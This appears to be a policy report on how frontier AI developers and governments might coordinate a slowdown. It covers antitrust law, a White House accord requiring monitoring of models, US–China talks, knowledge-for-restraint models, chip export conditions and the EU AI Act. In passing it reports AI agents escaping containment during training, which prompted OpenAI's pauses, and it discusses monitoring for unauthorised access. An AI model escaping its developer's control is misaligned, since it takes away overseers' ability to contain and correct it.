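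Since the leading Chinese open-weight models are about four to seven months behind, a slowdown confined to American companies would provide much less than a year of extra time. It might provide more to the extent that Chinese developers distil American models. Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead through chip controls and better protection against theft. But a government that sees rivals trying to widen their lead has less reason to trust their proposal for mutual restraint.

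### A law that penalises cooperation

American companies that wanted to slow down together also faced the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to limit output, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Holland & Knight warns that a joint slowdown could be treated as automatically illegal, in which case a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal. A promise to share safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would be easier to defend.

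Companies that agree to wait for one another therefore risk a lawsuit, while a company that races ahead risks nothing under the Sherman Act. One such lawsuit came nine days after Amodei's essay. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

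*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Officials were unenthusiastic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allows some cooperation on safety and offered to meet any company with a concern.

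Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement under which companies can share technical information about cyber threats. A similar statement for AI would help developers warn one another about a dangerous flaw. It would not necessarily cover an agreement about how fast to develop models, which is much closer to a decision about output. It also would not bind private plaintiffs, who could still sue.

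### The accord of 29 September

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 29 September, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named using Trump's preferred term for AI. The first five companies develop frontier models, and Nvidia is best known for the chips that run them.

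The accord calls for four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, including unauthorised access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

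The accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalty, and does not limit how fast companies develop frontier AI, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality.

The accord required little change from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so their compliance will be little evidence of the accord's strength. Compliance by Meta and xAI would be better evidence because their safety records were weaker.

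On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA (2026) gives the dates they set. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, a weaker promise than the others. They agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026).

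The dates make it easier to detect a company that does nothing. Outsiders can see whether it has announced an auditor, but will find it harder to judge what the auditor is allowed to examine. A company that misses a date faces criticism and perhaps the government's displeasure.

### China and the other developers outside the accord

Of the seven developers within 10 points of the top of Epoch AI's index in May, four signed the accord (counting Google's signature as Google DeepMind's). The other three are the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. DeepSeek and Canada's Cohere did not sign either, nor did Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 White House commitments.

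The official Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Some Chinese developers later limited their models' hacking abilities, but that falls short of agreeing to slow down.

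The two governments have made more progress on exchanging information. After Xi visited Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither government's statement mentions slowing AI development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI".

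On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. Such an exchange is much easier than a slowdown because a country that shares a test does not fall behind if the other fails to use it. A warning about an escaped agent can also help both countries. This kind of cooperation may build some of the trust and technical skill that a later agreement would need.

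### Shared danger, small numbers or self-interest?

OpenAI's two training pauses are the best evidence that danger alone can make restraint worthwhile. It stopped both times without an agreement, a legal order or a promise from its rivals to do the same. This resembles the case in Fudenberg and Koh's model where the hazard is high enough for a firm to slow down whatever its rival does. But OpenAI was mainly protecting itself from its own agents, and it resumed training once it believed it could contain them. A developer has less reason to pause when the harm would fall mostly on others or when the pause would have to be longer.

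The small number of leading developers helps to explain how quickly they responded to Amodei. Four of them took a common public position within nine hours, and six signed the accord 17 days after the essay. But they did not agree on how fast to develop AI. They needed the government's permission to do so safely, and the government wanted to win the race. The other frontier firms were also in a country that was suspicious of the whole idea. Five American developers can negotiate more easily than eight or ten from both countries, but a slowdown among the five lasts only until the others catch up.

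Critics suspected that the leading developers wanted rules to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone. A smaller developer might object because the plan favoured the leaders, or simply because it disliked the cost of safety.

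Musk's endorsement fits this explanation less well, because his company was not in the lead and had little reason to preserve the existing order. He might still have gained if the leaders slowed down more than his company did. The accord gives the leaders little protection, since it does not stop newcomers from competing or grant the exemption. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before acting on safety, and he postponed the company's share sale, citing safety work.

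Self-interest and real concern can also support the same policy. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes his account of how good practices spread, in which Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can penalise a careless developer without any agreement. thezvi replies that Anthropic's effort to lead by example also encourages others to race, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

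David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show their call for a slowdown to be a bid for favourable rules. A refusal would not prove this, because a developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still be unwilling to do so alone, as it would lose ground while the danger from its rivals remained. OpenAI's September pause does not reveal its motives either, since it followed a particular breach and ended once OpenAI had tightened its security.

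## Making access to chips, knowledge and markets depend on compliance

A company that breaks the White House accord loses nothing it needs to build or sell AI. Several proposals would change this by offering developers or states benefits such as technical knowledge, advanced chips or customers for as long as they follow a safety norm. The spread of frontier capability can strengthen such an offer, because each new developer that relies on the benefits would lose them by breaking the norm, but it can also weaken the offer if a newcomer supplies the same benefits without conditions.

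### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal of this kind between two states; its title refers to the similar bargain in the nuclear regime. The states compete to be first to develop "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would change the balance of power between them. Neither knows how many discoveries this will take. Discoveries along the way bring benefits, but research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

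Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the laggard stays the same distance behind. The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, the two race from then on.

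In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research costs a state 1 unit per period. It has a 40% chance of producing a discovery and causes accidents that do an average of 0.25 units of damage to each state. A discovery is worth 0.9 units per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each if both have it. Each new discovery by the leader has a 10% chance of being transformative AI, in which case the winner gains 1 unit per period and the other state loses 4. The discount factor is 0.95. The table uses these values to compare keeping the deal with breaking it and racing.

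| Leader's advantage, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. If it is three behind, the leader has so little to fear that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. The deal works only when the gap is two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In this example, diffusion that narrows the gap from three discoveries to two makes cooperation possible, but diffusion that narrows it further to one rules it out again.

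The outcome also depends on the stakes. If the penalty for losing is only 1 unit per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal whatever the gap, but the leader would always refuse because it has less reason to avoid a race. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal.

Paying the laggard to hold back works in some cases, but the leader can stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race. The leader's advantage grows with every discovery it keeps, so a laggard that expects this will start racing before it falls that far behind, and the two may never agree. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to retaliate. Access to a hosted model is more like money, because customers can use the model without learning how to build one.

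The deal can sometimes survive without inspections. Stafford and Trager consider a laggard that can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It may choose not to if transformative AI is probably far off or accidents are likely, since an accident would expose the secret research. They also consider a leader that can hide its discoveries and must share one at fixed intervals. This arrangement can also work, but a leader whose research goes badly for a while may have nothing new to share, and the deal then collapses even though nobody cheated.

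The model has only two states. If a third state had the same knowledge as the leader, the laggard could break the deal and still get some of what the leader withheld.

### What four designs would withhold

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole countries. A country would qualify if its laws and regulators held AI developers to agreed standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. As with the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, the threat would grow stronger as more countries joined.

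Governments can attach conditions to chip exports without creating a new organisation. The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2025 it allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. But a government may want something other than safety in return. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the revenue.

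Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND. Members would make their military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware or embedding an identifying mark, so that rivals would have less reason to suspect hidden weapons. Other states would have to do the same to receive military AI technology or security guarantees. The cartel would not limit how capable AI becomes.

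In July 2026 Hassabis, who was then running Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of its funding, and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rule could cover foreign and open-weight models, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind in August but remains its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

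| Design | What is withheld | From whom | How others detect a breach | If an outsider supplies the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Export markets, possibly chips | Everyone in an uncertified country | Audits of national regulators | Uncertified countries trade with one another |
| Conditional chip exports | Advanced chips | Buyers that break the conditions | Reports, inspections and checks built into chips | Buyers switch to other chips |
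| AI cartel | Military AI and security guarantees | States that do not adopt the markers | Audits of military systems | States buy unmarked systems elsewhere |
| Standards body | The American market, once tests are compulsory | Frontier models that fail or skip the tests | Tests before release | Users download a published model |

### How each design would detect a breach

Certification reduces the number of inspections an international body must make. If 20 developers work in four countries, the body audits four regulators, which supervise the developers. But a government may be reluctant to expose violations by its leading company. The import ban is also hard to apply, since a customs officer cannot tell which AI model helped to design a car.

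A chip can help verify its own location by answering a coded message from a trusted server, because the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels 300 km per millisecond and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. If a chip licensed for Malaysia were secretly in Beijing, about 4,500 km from a server in Singapore, its reply would take at least 30 milliseconds. This could expose smuggling, but knowing a chip's location does not show whether its owner skipped a safety test.

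Researchers at RAND have also studied chips that need a renewable licence to keep working. The supplier could punish a breach by withholding the renewal, without other governments having to agree on a penalty. But buyers may be unwilling to depend on such a chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip could be tracked or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied.

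Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI" because inspecting a general-purpose AI model, unlike inspecting a nuclear power plant, could expose secrets that a country's army and economy both depend on. Markers on military systems would reveal less. But Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would fail if members could gain a large or lasting advantage by cheating. A government that expects AI to bring decisive military superiority would therefore have little reason to join.

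Companies might join the AI cartel for commercial reasons, because governments are major customers and can refuse to buy from companies that don't meet the standard. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American chemical companies could have lost $600 million a year if they had been excluded from the markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Hassabis's standards body would examine each model directly. He wants it to develop tests that developers have not seen, so that developers cannot prepare their models for them. But tests before release would not catch a model that escaped during training. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that outside evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves, and that companies must also have a duty to fix the problems evaluators find.

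### A standards body without legal power

Hassabis modelled his proposal on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Federal law gives FINRA its power by requiring most firms that trade for the public to belong to it. Amodei wanted a stronger body, a federal agency that from its first day could block a model's release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

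Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog working before the end of the year. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was developing a standards body with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies now plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch the body by early 2027. They have not settled its enforcement powers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

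The White House had drafted an order for a body with public authority. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new AI regulation, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. 李 also reports that the first assessments are not expected to cover Meta and many open-weight developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the founders of the planned safety organization, could refuse a certificate to a careless outside developer, but withholding it would matter only if customers asked for one.

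Even a compulsory test would do little to stop people from using open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) reported both the model's arrival and growing support for Hassabis's idea.

### The European market

The European Union already makes access to its large market depend on compliance. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties.

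Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does.

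Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If the chance of detection were 10%, the expected fine would be at most €60 million, so a violation worth €100 million to the developer would still be profitable.

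No fine under these powers is publicly known. This is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be, because it has had the powers for only a few months and must hear a company's defence before imposing a fine. The Act also gives companies until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The threat of exclusion is also limited because a company can choose to leave. If a developer makes €1.2 billion of profit a year in the EU, it will prefer to withdraw rather than accept a norm that costs more than that. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models already grants no rights to people or companies based in the EU.

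A larger combined market would support a stricter norm. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil join EU members in requiring safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). If the developer made €3 billion in profit across these markets, it would accept up to €3 billion of compliance costs to keep them. The National reports that Britain also wants to build a regulatory coalition during its G20 presidency, but that the principles King Charles launched with AI companies in December are not meant to shape future regulation.

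### Which inputs remain scarce

As with Oye's embargo, one supplier that ignores a condition on access is enough to undermine it. If each supplier has an independent 90% chance of honouring the condition, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three suppliers and 35% with ten.

A developer can have reason to reject a supplier's safety conditions even if the chips it can get elsewhere are worse. Suppose a steady supply of the best chips is worth 100 units to a developer, and complying with the supplier's safety conditions reduces that to 80. If unconditional chips from elsewhere are worth 70, the developer gains 10 by complying. If they are worth 85, it does better to buy those instead.

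The Taiwanese company TSMC still makes most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lacks the choke points of other technologies, and cite DeepSeek's progress despite export controls. That progress shows how much a developer can do with limited hardware, but it does not show that the hardware has become easy to make. A more immediate difficulty is that several governments share control of the supply. The National reports that a new measure to restrict China's access to chips faces opposition in the Netherlands.

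China produced far fewer AI chips than Nvidia in mid-2025. An American official estimated that June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year, while Nvidia sells millions. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of chipmaking machine but had not yet made working chips with it. Chinese output has probably grown since then, and export controls give China's government and companies a strong reason to increase it.

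Smuggling is another source of chips. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If one developer had all 140,000, they would be enough for a very large data centre. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro over an alleged smuggling scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. Developers can also rent chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on rented Nvidia chips.

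Losing access to American chips seems to slow a developer down rather than stop it. The United States has required a licence for sales of American technology to Z.ai since January 2025, yet the company's GLM-5.2 was only months behind the best closed models. The United States imposed the restriction over Z.ai's alleged links to the Chinese military, so it gave the company no reason to improve its safety testing. Access can work as a reward only if a developer can regain it by complying with safety norms.

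Knowledge is harder to withhold than chips, since open-weight developers publish much of what a leader could offer and followers can distil some of the rest. A ban on selling to customers is difficult to evade, but it matters little to a developer that earns its money at home or gives its models away. For a Chinese developer with few European customers, access to chips is a more valuable reward than access to the European market, at least until it can buy enough good chips from Huawei.
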